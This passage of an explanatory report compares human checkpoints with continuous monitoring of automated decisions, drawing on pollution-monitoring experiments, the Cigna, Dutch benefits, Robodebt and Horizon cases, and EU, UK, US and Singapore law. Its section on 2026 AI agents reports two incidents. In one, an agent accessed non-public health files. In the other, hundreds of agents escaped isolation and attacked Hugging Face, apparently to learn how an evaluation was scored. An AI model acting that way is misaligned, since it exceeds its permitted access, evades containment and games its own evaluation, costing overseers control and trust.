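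Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous Emissions Monitoring Systems (CEMS) in India*, found no difference in pollution between the plants that reported their readings to the regulator and the control group. They offer three possible explanations. The experiment might have missed a real effect because the sample was fairly small and the measurements noisy. Both groups may have changed their behaviour, because the control plants were installing the same devices, though without reporting their readings. Or the reporting plants may have carried on as before because the readings could not be used to punish them.

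If the second explanation is right and the control plants also had monitors, the experiment tested only the effect of sending the readings to the regulator, although EPIC India describes it as a comparison of plants with and without monitors. One pair of figures is consistent with improvement in both groups. The plants' average particle concentration was about 340 milligrams per cubic metre before the experiment, more than twice the legal limit of 150, and about 174 in a survey of Surat plants at the start of 2019. However, the two surveys covered overlapping but not identical sets of plants, and anything else that changed in Surat could have caused the fall.

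The weekly ranking may also have weakened the experiment. The regulator could contact only five plants a week for high emissions, about 4 percent of the 121 treated plants in the main comparison. A plant could exceed the limit all year without receiving a message, as long as five others were worse each week. It could also avoid the visit by ranking sixth in the fourth week. Visits did not begin until September 2018, six months after the first text messages.

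In their 2025 paper, Greenstone and colleagues state that the earlier experiment showed the monitors alone had no effect. The 2020 report calls the effect unclear, which is the safer reading. The experiment does show that a regulator can receive far more information without any visible improvement in air quality.

### The emissions market

The third experiment ran from September 2019 to April 2021, with a long break for the COVID-19 lockdown. All 318 plants had to install monitors. The regulator moved 162 of them into an emissions market and left 156 under the old rules.

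Each permit allowed a plant to emit one kilogram of particles. The regulator gave away 80 percent of the permits and offered the rest at auction, and plants could trade them. After each period of four to six weeks, the regulator compared every plant's emissions with its permits. If a plant had too few, the regulator took 200 rupees from its deposit for each missing permit. In the first period, one plant emitted 4,716 kilograms with permits for only 1,456. The fine for the other 3,260 kilograms was 652,000 rupees, more than ten times what the permits would have cost.

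Plants in the market held enough permits 99 percent of the time. Only 66 percent of them had met the old limit at the start, but the two figures are not comparable because a plant could comply with the new rule by buying permits without becoming any cleaner. The fall in emissions is better evidence. Greenstone and colleagues estimate that emissions fell by 20 to 30 percent relative to the control plants, depending on how they filled gaps in the readings. Those estimates are on a logarithmic scale and equal a fall of about 16 to 27 percent in ordinary terms.

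Because both groups had monitors, this difference can't be the effect of monitoring alone. The market also introduced fines, trading and a cap on total emissions instead of a limit on concentration. The regulator first set the cap at 280 tons a month by assuming that every plant ran at full capacity and emitted as much as the old limit allowed. Monitoring showed that this was too generous, so the regulator lowered the cap in steps to 170 tons, making it stricter than the old rules. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the tighter cap, which the regulator could have imposed in another way.

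However, the market could not have worked without continuous monitors, because a fine for each kilogram requires measuring total emissions, and an inspector's half-hour sample gives only the concentration at that time. The monitors also provided the evidence the regulator needed to correct the cap. The lender could likewise use monitoring to learn how many errors its review threshold misses and adjust the threshold accordingly.

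The researchers helped design the market and served on the committee that supervised it, so an independent trial elsewhere would make the result more convincing. They estimate that the benefits of expanding the market would be at least 25 times its costs, but they did not measure anyone's health, so the estimate relies on assumptions about how many deaths a given amount of pollution causes. Similarly, a lender that shows its monitoring has reduced errors would still have to find out how those errors affected applicants.

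### Why the consequences mattered

A simple calculation connects the three results. For a plant that considers only its costs, the price it can expect to pay for an extra kilogram of pollution is:

```
expected fine = p × q × F

p = chance that the regulator learns of the excess
q = chance that it then imposes a fine
F = fine per kilogram
```

In the market, the fine *F* was 200 rupees, and permits sold for 5 to 16 rupees at the weekly auctions. Even at 16 rupees, buying a permit was cheaper than risking the fine if the chance of being fined was above 8 percent. The regulator fined the first violators promptly, so plants had reason to think the chance was much higher.

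The random inspections raised *p*, but *q* stayed low for ordinary violations. Sending the monitors' readings to the regulator raised *p* much further, but *q* was close to zero for a plant outside the worst five, so the product of the two was still close to zero. This explanation fits all three results, though no experiment varied only the fines.

An alarm at the lender also helps only if someone acts on it. In the earlier example, daily monitoring detected a large fault after seven days, and the quarterly audit detected it after 45. If managers had to respond to an audit finding at once, but an alarm sat in a shared inbox for 38 days, the fault would last 45 days under either arrangement.

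The lender should therefore decide in advance what happens after an alarm. For example, its policy enforcement software could hold every refusal of the affected kind until someone finds the cause. Holding refusals after a false alarm would be expensive, so the lender would have to reserve automatic holds for a few important measures.

### When officials set a rule aside

Before the market, Gujarat's officials had wide discretion over penalties. They could close a plant, but they did so rarely and unpredictably. Greenstone and colleagues believe the market achieved high compliance because its fines followed a fixed formula and the regulator collected them immediately. The evidence is only suggestive, because the experiment did not test the same fines with and without discretion.

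One automatic rule did go wrong. To discourage plants from switching off their monitors, the market replaced missing readings with high estimates, which became more punitive as more data went missing, whatever the reason for the gap. When the market reopened after the lockdown, many plants were still closed and sending no data, so the rule charged them for pollution they said they had not produced. The plants petitioned the regulator, which gave them enough extra permits to cover the estimates. Without these permits, 37 plants would have been in violation for that period, and compliance over the whole experiment would have been 97 percent instead of 99.

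The intervention seems reasonable, since a closed plant does not burn coal. Defenders of human review have this kind of case in mind, because whoever wrote the rule had not foreseen a lockdown. But the regulator could apply the rule automatically and respond when the plants objected, without anyone having to approve every fine.

That worked partly because the plants' operators could object. They could see the charge, they knew whether their plants had been running, and the head of their trade association sat on the market's supervisory committee. Many refused applicants have none of these advantages, so waiting for objections would protect them less well.

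People can also abuse exceptions. An official who excuses 37 firms may be correcting a mistake or giving in to industry pressure, and the number of exceptions doesn't show which. The lender should record the reason and evidence for each override, and have someone outside the team examine a random sample.

The three experiments suggest dividing the work between officials and fixed rules, although none tested this directly. Inspectors' judgment was valuable for deciding where to look, and fixed rules may have made the consequences more credible. Officials were useful again when a rule did not fit the circumstances. At the lender, this would mean letting reviewers add files to those the risk score selects. Managers would have less freedom to ignore an alarm but could still correct a rule that was clearly giving wrong results.

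It is unknown whether the continuous readings helped inspectors choose which plants to inspect. Greenstone and colleagues expected the regulator to use the readings this way but lacked the inspection data to check. This use would have been the closest parallel to the lender's plan, in which information from software guides people's attention.

### Firms respond to inspection, but most software does not

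Monitoring factories can reduce pollution by deterring violations as well as by finding them, because a manager may behave better when an inspector might come. Monitoring a lender's credit model has no such deterrent effect on the software, which produces the same answer for the same application whether or not anyone is watching. The model's error rate will fall only if a person finds the fault and repairs it.

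The lender cannot use the pollution studies to estimate how much it would benefit, because the 1.6 percent gap in the United States and most of what happened in Gujarat's market reflect changes in human behaviour. The detection-delay calculations are a better guide to how soon the lender would find a fault in its software, but they leave out repair time.

The people around the software respond to being monitored. Reviewers may read more carefully before an audit, and a manager whose bonus depends on the measured error rate may press them to record fewer errors. A supplier may prepare a special version of its model for a test. Engineers can also build software that behaves differently under inspection, as Volkswagen's did when it reduced diesel cars' emissions during official tests. A lender that buys its credit model should therefore check the model's real decisions as well as its decisions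 on known test cases.

A pollution regulator that finds a violation has to get someone else to fix it, whereas the lender can correct its own software, and one repair can improve thousands of later decisions. But the lender may leave wrongful refusals uncorrected because the applicants bear most of the harm, just as a factory saves money by polluting because other people breathe the smoke. If finding those errors costs more than the interest the lender would earn on the missing loans, it may have no financial reason to solve the problem, even with better monitoring. An outside authority, or a duty to compensate applicants, could give it one.

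### Gaps in the readings

Continuous monitoring also gives people a new way to hide a problem: they can stop recording at the right moment. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 pollution monitors in the United States for signs of strategic shutdowns and found clusters of monitors with such signs in 14 metropolitan areas. Most monitors do not seem to have been part of such a cluster, but the result is a reason not to assume that a monitor capable of running all day has done so.

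The same concern applies to the Gujarat market. Market plants reported more of their data than control plants, probably because missing readings were expensive, though the control plants had largely caught up by the end of the study. Greenstone and colleagues could not test whether plants polluted more while their monitors were silent. They calculated that the estimated benefit would shrink substantially only if emissions during the gaps were much higher at market plants than at control plants.

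A complete set of readings can still be inaccurate. Plants in Gujarat bought their own monitors, and each one had to be calibrated against a sample taken by hand. An earlier study in the state found that laboratories could report false results when the plants they tested were paying them. In the 2020 report, Greenstone and colleagues checked the monitors against other measures of pollution and found strong correlations, which makes widespread tampering less likely. But they did this before the market opened, when plants had little reason to tamper because the readings could not lead to fines. The check therefore can't show how plants behaved once they had to pay for each recorded kilogram of pollution.

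The lender faces a similar choice about incomplete records. Suppose 1,000 of its 100,000 monthly decisions are missing from the audit trail. If it leaves them out, the measured error rate stays at about 2 percent, and a team can hide errors by losing records. If it counts them all as errors, the rate rises to about 3 percent, which gives the team a strong reason to keep the log running. But if a power cut caused the gap, the lender would spend days looking for a fault in a credit model that was working properly.

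The lender would do better to count missing records separately and set an alarm for them. An investigator could then check the log against an independent record, such as the post room's list of letters. If refusals are missing from the log more often than grants, the lender should read those files before it trusts the error rate.

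## Cases in which checkpoints, scores or records failed

The hypothetical lender discussed so far wants to find its own errors. Several real organisations had less reason to look for theirs, and court cases, inquiries and journalists have since documented errors that their reviewers missed and their scores and records didn't show.

### Cigna's bulk denials

Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, uses software called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", to check whether its policy accepts certain tests and treatments for a patient's diagnosis. If so, Cigna pays the claim automatically. If not, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor on the company's staff, whose approval is required to deny it.

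In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, taking an average of 1.2 seconds for each. The report drew on internal records and interviews with former employees, who said that doctors signed denials in batches without opening patient files. One doctor said that signing 50 took ten seconds.

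Cigna (2023) replied that the media had misrepresented the process. According to the company's fact sheet, PxDx covers only about 50 low-cost procedures, 94 percent of the claims it checks are paid automatically, and medical directors review the rest. Cigna also denies that the matching involves an algorithm, though it does in the ordinary sense of the word. In the *Joint Scheduling Report*, which both sides filed in a lawsuit over PxDx, the company's lawyers call the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but give no other figure.

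By Cigna's own account, this was closer to targeted review than to a checkpoint on every case, because a rule let 94 percent of claims through and sent the other 6 percent to people. Targeted review is meant to give reviewers time to read the selected cases more closely, but if ProPublica's figure is right, Cigna's doctors did not read them closely. At five minutes each, 300,000 reviews would have taken 25,000 hours.

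Nobody paid for those hours because a review could cost as much as it saved. Former executives told ProPublica that denying a claim after the usual review by a nurse and a doctor could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests. Cigna had therefore paid many small claims without reviewing them. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list, and estimated that it would refuse 17,800 claims a year that it had previously paid, saving $2.4 million, or about $135 per refusal. A saving that small is worthwhile only if refusing a claim costs almost nothing. Under Chow's rule, a review isn't worthwhile if it costs more than the error it might prevent, but the rule doesn't determine whether the unreviewed claim should be paid or refused.

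None of this shows how many denials were wrong. A doctor can correctly refuse a claim in one second if the diagnosis code plainly doesn't support the test, and the executive who developed PxDx told ProPublica that it identified claims Cigna had a right to deny. ProPublica later reported that, according to a congressional committee chair, members of Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five refusals to authorise treatment in advance, and about 80 percent of the appealed refusals were overturned. But advance authorisation is a different process, and people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case.

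One patient's experience suggests that more time for review would not always have helped. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency, and Cigna refused to pay. A second Cigna doctor reviewed his appeal and upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although van Terheyden could hardly have documented one without a test. An outside reviewer reversed the decision seven months after the test. The second doctor had looked at the records and still reached the wrong answer, so having a reviewer from outside the company mattered more in this case than having a slower review.

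Cigna adopted the system more than a decade before the press described it. The company already had one component of continuous oversight, a monthly scorecard that told its medical directors how many PxDx cases they had cleared. Cigna could have used the same figures to flag implausibly short reviews, but it apparently used them to track output. Appeals would have revealed little, since an internal document predicted that only 5 percent of patients would appeal. A better check would have been for outside doctors to open the patient files for a random sample of denials.

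Patients sued Cigna in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California in July 2023. The court's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) let part of the case continue. The patients' insurance plans required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary. The judge held that Cigna could not read this as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". At that stage, however, a judge must assume that the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the order doesn't settle how long the doctors spent reviewing claims. The judge also found that the claims of three of the six named plaintiffs had never gone through the PxDx algorithm.

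According to the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the judge dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits but allowed claims about how Cigna made its decisions. The patients could therefore win without proving that any denial was medically wrong, because the plans promised them a doctor's judgment as well as a correct decision.

*Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that on 30 October the plaintiffs asked the court to let them sue on behalf of 3 million members. Under the timetable both sides proposed in their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), written arguments over that request will last until March 2027. No trial has yet tested either side's account.

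### The Dutch benefits model

At the Dutch benefits agency, substantive human review of selected cases was part of the harm. Every month from April 2013 to November 2019, a model scored new and changed applications for rent and childcare benefits, and staff examined those with the highest scores. The model never decided who was entitled to a benefit. The agency's study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), reports almost 93,000 selected applications, or about 1,160 a month. Staff reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70 percent of them.

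That percentage measures what the staff did, not how many applications were wrong, so a lender would be mistaken to take it as proof of an excellent risk score. In a letter to parliament, the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2022), the junior finance minister, explained that staff applied the law strictly until the end of 2019. They could stop a family's childcare benefit and demand repayment if a document was missing or the parents had not paid a small part of their own contribution.

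The 2024 study examined 600 childcare applications that the model had selected. Staff had written to 448 of the applicants for information, received no reply or an incomplete one from 221, and sent reminders to only 71 of those. Where they sent no reminder, staff went straight to reducing or stopping the benefit. Some of these families may simply have missed a letter. A risk score trained on such outcomes would pick out people who don't answer letters, which is a severe case of the selective labels described earlier.

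The model also used Dutch citizenship as an indicator, though it could never cause a selection by itself. In July 2020 the data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found the agency's use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. A second indicator, the age of a person's citizen service number, was also linked to nationality because it showed how long someone had been in the country. The government drew parliament's attention to that link only in April 2022. A rule like the lender's R1, which blocks named categories of data, would have excluded the citizenship indicator but not the age of the service number.

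According to the letter, single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were overrepresented among those selected. This alone does not prove that the score was inaccurate, because these groups might have made more mistakes on a complicated form. To find out, the agency would have needed a random sample of all applications, judged by reviewers who did not know the score.

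The 2024 study tested only whether staff treated people selected by the model more harshly than people selected in other ways, and found no sign that they did. In childcare cases with incomplete replies, staff sent reminders more often to people selected by the model (71 of 221) than to those in the comparison group (14 of 197). However, the comparison group for rent benefits was unsuitable, and the study did not assess whether individual decisions were correct. If staff were too strict with everyone they checked, the model's selections still exposed people to that strictness, even if staff treated both groups equally.

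The childcare benefits affair cannot be attributed to the model alone, because officials harmed many families through investigations that began in other ways. Of the more than 80,000 people the model selected, about 5,500 (7 percent) are recognised victims of the affair. That percentage probably understates the connection, since roughly 67,000 of the selected applications were for rent benefits, a different scheme.

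The records also failed, and according to the study nobody can now determine whether a particular selection was justified. In December 2021 the government told parliament that the agency had not used the model in certain fraud investigations. Four months later, after questions from journalists, it corrected this statement and said that a screening team involved in starting those investigations had received the scores. Others had used the scores to choose addresses for inspection and in inquiries connected with terrorist financing. An audit trail should also record who receives a score, because a trail that ends when staff make a decision will miss this kind of reuse.

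Monitoring would plausibly have exposed the pattern years earlier. After the first few months of 2013, the agency could have compared the people selected with everyone receiving benefits, as the government did in its 2022 analysis. A checkpoint for every application would have removed the unequal selection but subjected everyone to the same strictness. Monitoring would not have corrected that strictness either. People who thought a decision unfair seldom challenged it formally. Almost 93,000 selected applications led to only 3,700 objections, or 4 percent.

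### Robodebt

Australia's government continued its Robodebt scheme even though people objected and tribunals agreed with them. The welfare agency had long compared the income that benefit recipients reported with tax records, and officials investigated any differences, for instance by asking employers for payslips. Robodebt, which began in 2015, automated much of this work. Software spread a person's annual income evenly across the year's fortnights, and if the result was higher than the income reported, the agency claimed a debt unless the person could disprove it.

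Averaging annual income across fortnights gives wrong figures whenever income is uneven. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and receives benefits for the other 13. Her annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the software would treat her as having hidden A$1,000 in each fortnight she truthfully reported earning nothing. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

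The royal commission on the scheme found in 2023 that government lawyers had advised in late 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income this way did not fit the law. Complaints were widespread by early 2017. That March, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which then heard disputes over benefits, ruled that averaged income could not prove a debt. The government could have taken the question to a court by appealing, but did not. The tribunal did not publish the ruling, which settled only one person's case, and the agency kept using the method for everyone else. The government did not stop relying on averaged income alone until November 2019, shortly before it conceded a test case in the Federal Court.

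Better detection would have made little difference here. Averaging continued for 32 months after the March 2017 ruling, and throughout that time the government had a clear signal that the method was unlawful. The old human check would have caught many of the false debts, because a payslip shows when somebody earned the money. It would also have limited the damage, since officials can ask for only so many payslips in a year. A rule that blocked any debt without evidence of fortnightly income would have worked as well and cost much less.

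The government had no obligation to respond when a tribunal rejected its method. If a rejection had automatically suspended the method until a court decided the question, the scheme could have ended in 2017. But the same government would have had to write that rule and keep it in force. The rule would also sometimes halt a lawful method after a mistaken ruling, so it makes most sense where a wrong decision is hard for the affected person to undo.

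### The Post Office and Horizon

British Post Office branches began using Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in 1999. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office usually held the sub-postmaster, the self-employed person running the branch, responsible for the money. More than 900 people were convicted over such shortfalls, most in prosecutions brought by the Post Office itself. In December 2019 the High Court found that errors in Horizon could create false shortfalls and that Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster knowing.

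Fujitsu held detailed records of the transactions, which an expert could have searched for signs of such errors. But the sub-postmasters had no direct access to them. Their accuser, the Post Office, decided whether to request the records. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, it found that the Post Office had often failed to obtain this data and had not disclosed what it knew about problems with Horizon. Hash chains would not have fixed this, because they make changes to records detectable but do not give defendants access to them.

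The case also shows that a checkpoint can fail even when people spend hours on it, if they all start from the same wrong figure. In each prosecution, investigators, lawyers and a court saw the software's figures, and they had far more time than the lender's reviewers. English law presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and the defendants could not easily get that evidence.

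Monitoring across branches would have had a better chance of revealing the faults in the Post Office's Horizon system. A single shortfall may be theft, but if many people with clean records report unexplained shortfalls after a new system arrives, the system is an obvious possible cause. To investigate it, the Post Office would have had to treat the complaints as evidence about Horizon instead of as excuses. Sub-postmasters led by Alan Bates eventually exposed the faults by suing, twenty years after the system's introduction. A simpler safeguard would have been to give every accused sub-postmaster the full transaction data and the record of known errors.

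### AI agents in 2026

Two incidents in 2026 involved AI agents, which can act faster than people can approve each step. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, 44 to 74 days later. A quarterly audit with no other monitoring would take 45 days on average to find a fault, so OpenAI took about that long or longer.

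The delay was shorter in July, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI established that its own agents were probably responsible.

Records were useful after the attack. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Investigators can produce such counts only if someone has kept the messages. METR could also infer the attack's purpose, which seemed to be mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored.

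People can use an audit trail to explain an attack afterward, but it can't help them stop the attack unless someone reads it in time. A human checkpoint could not have kept up either, because reading the 70,000 messages and files at 30 seconds each would have taken one person 583 hours. Automatic enforcement looks more promising, because software can block connections to outside systems without determining why an agent is attempting them. But it would have to cover every route out, and these agents were already supposed to be contained.

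### The cases side by side

| Case | What existed | What failed | How long it lasted | What might have caught it sooner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigna | Doctors' approval; counts of cases cleared | Time for review, on press accounts | More than ten years before press reports | Outside doctors checking a random sample |
| Dutch benefits | Risk score; manual review | Fair selection; lenient handling of small mistakes | Six and a half years | Comparing selected people with all recipients |
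| Robodebt | Complaints; tribunal rulings | Any duty to act on them | More than four years | Automatic suspension after a ruling |
| Horizon | Detailed transaction records; trials | Access to the records | Twenty years | Giving the accused the data |
| Medicare files | Unclear | Prompt detection | At least 44 days | An alarm on access to outside systems |
| Hugging Face | Isolation; stored messages | Isolation | Three days, and a week more to identify the agents | Blocking all routes out |

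The better design depends on the case. A human check would probably have helped most in Australia, and monitoring would have helped most in the Netherlands. In the Cigna and Post Office cases, the reviewer's independence and access to evidence mattered more than whether the review happened once or continuously.

### What failures cannot show

These cases are a poor guide to how often each design fails, because this section includes only failures. Suppose 1,000 organisations use checkpoints and 20 of them have a scandal, while 100 use targeted review and 5 have one. Anyone who collects the scandals will find four times as many involving checkpoints, although the failure rate is 2 percent for checkpoints and 5 percent for targeted review. To calculate the rates, a researcher also has to count the organisations that had no scandal, which are rarely written about.

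Journalists, regulators and the people affected exposed most of these faults, which can make internal monitoring look less useful than it is. If a lender's monitoring finds a misread bank statement format within a week, engineers correct it and the public never hears of it. Outsiders learn only about the faults that insiders missed or chose to ignore.

Good records can make an organisation look worse than its competitors. ProPublica could report a figure of 1.2 seconds per denial because Cigna tracked how fast its doctors worked. An insurer with equally fast doctors but no such records would have given journalists much less evidence.

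Claims about what would have prevented a scandal also rely on hindsight. In 2013, an analyst would have had many characteristics by which to compare the Dutch agency's applicants, and no scandal yet to show that nationality was the right one. Several things also failed at once, which makes it hard to separate their effects. Fewer families might have lost their benefits if the agency had kept its risk score and sent more reminders, but we can't tell from the cases how many fewer.

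A single failure can still refute a sweeping claim. Horizon shows that detailed records are not enough to protect the people they describe, and Robodebt shows that an organisation may leave a fault uncorrected even after learning of it. To learn how common such failures are, researchers would have to choose organisations before knowing how they had performed. Industry sources told ProPublica that other large insurers run systems similar to Cigna's, so independent doctors could re-examine a random sample of denials from each and compare the error rates.

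## What the law requires and what organisations have in place

In the European Union, an organisation may let software decide without a person approving each case, but only if the decision falls under one of three legal exceptions. The person affected can usually demand a human review afterwards. These conditions still apply when the organisation keeps an audit trail, has a monitoring team and checks a random sample of decisions. The UK loosened its version of the rule in 2026, and the American and Singaporean rules described below rarely require human approval of every decision. Continuous oversight can therefore lawfully replace many human checkpoints, as long as somebody is available when an applicant objects.

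### Decisions that nobody reads

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. The regulation gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Software may make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person express a view, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Stricter limits apply to data on matters such as health and ethnicity.

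The hypothetical lender's software decides 88,000 applications a month without a reviewer reading them. Even if reviewers later check a random sample of 1,000, software alone will have decided all 88,000, so the lender needs an exception for them. It would probably argue that automation is necessary for the contract. In their guidelines, Europe's data protection authorities interpret "necessary" narrowly and consider whether a less intrusive method would work. But they accept that an employer who receives tens of thousands of job applications may need software to sift them. The lender could make the same argument about its 100,000 applications, although a critic could reply that it should hire more reviewers. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed an amendment that would settle this in the lender's favour by allowing the contract exception even where a person could have made the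 decision.

A hurried checkpoint may not avoid Article 22 either. According to the guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider the relevant data. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied the article to Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts because it found that the human involvement was little more than symbolic. A court could reach the same conclusion about a lender whose reviewers have 108 seconds per file, and the lender would then still need one of the article's exceptions.

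Reviewers also need time to handle requests for human intervention, which applicants have a right to make. Suppose the software refuses a fifth of the 88,000 unread applications, or 17,600. If 4 percent of those applicants object, as happened with applications selected by the Dutch benefits model, reviews of 15 minutes each will take 176 hours a month. If half object, reviews will take 2,200 of the lender's 3,000 hours and leave little time for the files that the risk score selects.

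The EU's new consumer credit directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, may lead to more objections. When a lender uses automated processing to assess a consumer's creditworthiness, it must tell the consumer about the right to human intervention. The consumer can ask for an explanation, give their own account and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. If the translator wanted her €18,000 for private use, she would have these rights even if a reviewer had confirmed the refusal.

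### The SCHUFA judgment and the score that selects files

SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the result to lenders. A woman who had been refused a loan asked it to explain her score. SCHUFA described its method in outline but kept the weights secret, and argued that it only supplied information and its customers made their own decisions. The German court that heard her case observed that a bank almost always refuses a consumer loan when the score is too low.

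In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held in case C-634/21 that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to begin, carry out or end a contract. The court reasoned that applicants would otherwise have a gap in their protection. SCHUFA, the credit agency, would escape Article 22 of the GDPR because the bank makes the decision, and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated. The court also treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it, which matters because so few people complain.

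The judgment did not define "draws strongly", and it concerned a score that predicts repayment. The risk score that the lender uses for review predicts whether a decision is wrong and only determines who reads the file. If this score is low, the credit model's refusal of the translator's application stands, so the credit model's output is the decision that affects her. On this reading, the risk score alone would usually fall outside Article 22, but the automated refusal would not.

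The answer could change if selection itself harms people. If the lender freezes every high-scored application for three weeks and an applicant loses a house because of the delay, the score has significantly affected her before any reviewer opens her file. The Dutch benefits model is a harder case, because officials made the decisions but the score selected which families faced their strict treatment. A court that followed the reasoning in SCHUFA might ask how strongly staff relied on the score when they decided to stop a benefit. The lender can reduce this risk by limiting how long selection may delay a decision and by hiding each file's score from the reviewer.

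In the later *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* case, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how her data had affected the result. It said that a complicated formula would not be enough, but that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might help. A lender with a good audit trail can work this out by rerunning the decision with one input changed.

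### The EU AI Act

The AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including software that assesses a person's creditworthiness or decides on public benefits. It divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. A lender that builds its own credit model has both sets of duties.

| Article | Who must act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it records events automatically |
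| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee, override and stop it |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign competent staff, monitor the system, keep logs, and suspend use if there is a serious risk |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on performance for as long as the system is in use |

Under Article 14, human oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context, and overseers should be aware of automation bias. A person does not have to approve each decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

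The articles are more useful together than separately. Suppose the lender's statement reader misreads one bank's format in 50 applications a month. The lender's own monitoring may reveal that something is wrong, and the log lets an investigator trace the misread figures. Once the lender reports the fault, the supplier can search for it among other customers. If ten similar lenders use the product and share their data, the supplier could find 500 misread files a month, which are much easier to notice than 50.

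The Act sets no maximum error rate or detection delay, so a lender could monitor slowly and still comply. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short for loans, because the first useful repayment data arrive at about the time the lender may delete the logs. Banks and other regulated financial institutions keep their logs with the records that financial law already requires, and they meet the deployer's monitoring duty by following financial rules on internal governance. Their financial supervisor's expectations may therefore matter more to them than the wording of Article 26.

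None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval. Breast screening software is a medical device, so it would normally belong to the later group. Article 22 already applies and will continue to apply alongside the Act.

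### Rules in the UK, the United States and Singapore

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22. GLACIS (2026), a vendor's guide to AI rules in UK finance, dates the change to 5 February 2026. Organisations may now usually let software alone make significant decisions without relying on one of the three exceptions, though the old limits largely remain where a decision uses sensitive data. The organisation must inform the person, allow them to respond, provide human intervention on request and let them contest the result. A decision counts as automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement", so an organisation cannot avoid these duties by having someone approve the software's output without considering it. A lender in London could use the software to refuse the translator without the exception that a lender in Paris would still need.

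In the United States, memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025 binds federal agencies but not private lenders. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people. Agencies must test these systems before use, and Rao and colleagues cite the memorandum as the source of agencies' duty to monitor continuously. The memorandum also calls for human oversight suited to the use, and timely human review and appeal where appropriate. An agency that cannot meet the minimum practices must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

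California's privacy agency has written rules for businesses that use software to replace, or substantially replace, human decisions about matters such as work, housing and credit. Businesses that already use such software must comply by 1 January 2027. Businesses must notify people beforehand and usually let them opt out, unless they offer an appeal to a person with authority to overturn the decision. The rules count a person as involved in a decision only if they understand the software's output, examine it with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. Businesses must also assess the risks and review that assessment at least every three years. For many lenders, much of their data is exempt because a federal financial privacy law covers it.

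Singapore has relied on guidance. In November 2025 its central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, proposed guidelines under which financial firms would match their controls, including human oversight and monitoring, to each system's risk. In January 2026 the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority released a voluntary framework for AI agents. It advises organisations to limit in advance what an agent can do, require human approval at significant points such as irreversible actions, and monitor the agent while it runs. Of the texts discussed here, this framework is the closest to continuous oversight because it combines policy enforcement, targeted review and monitoring.

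| Rule | Person for each case | Person on request | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, unless an exception applies | Yes, under the contract and consent exceptions | Not in the article |
| EU AI Act | Only for some biometric identification | Explanation only | Yes |
| UK Act of 2025 | Only for some uses of sensitive data | Yes | Not in its rules on automated decisions |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | No | Yes, where appropriate | Yes |
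| California's privacy rules | No | Opt-out or appeal | Risk assessment reviewed every three years |
| Singapore's guidance | For significant actions by agents | No legal right | Yes |

Of the jurisdictions compared here, the EU has the strictest requirement for human involvement, and it separately requires monitoring. In the others, an organisation can generally let software decide first and involve a person later. The applicant then has to notice the mistake, which is hard if it is in a credit file she has never seen.

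### What the UK's financial regulator found

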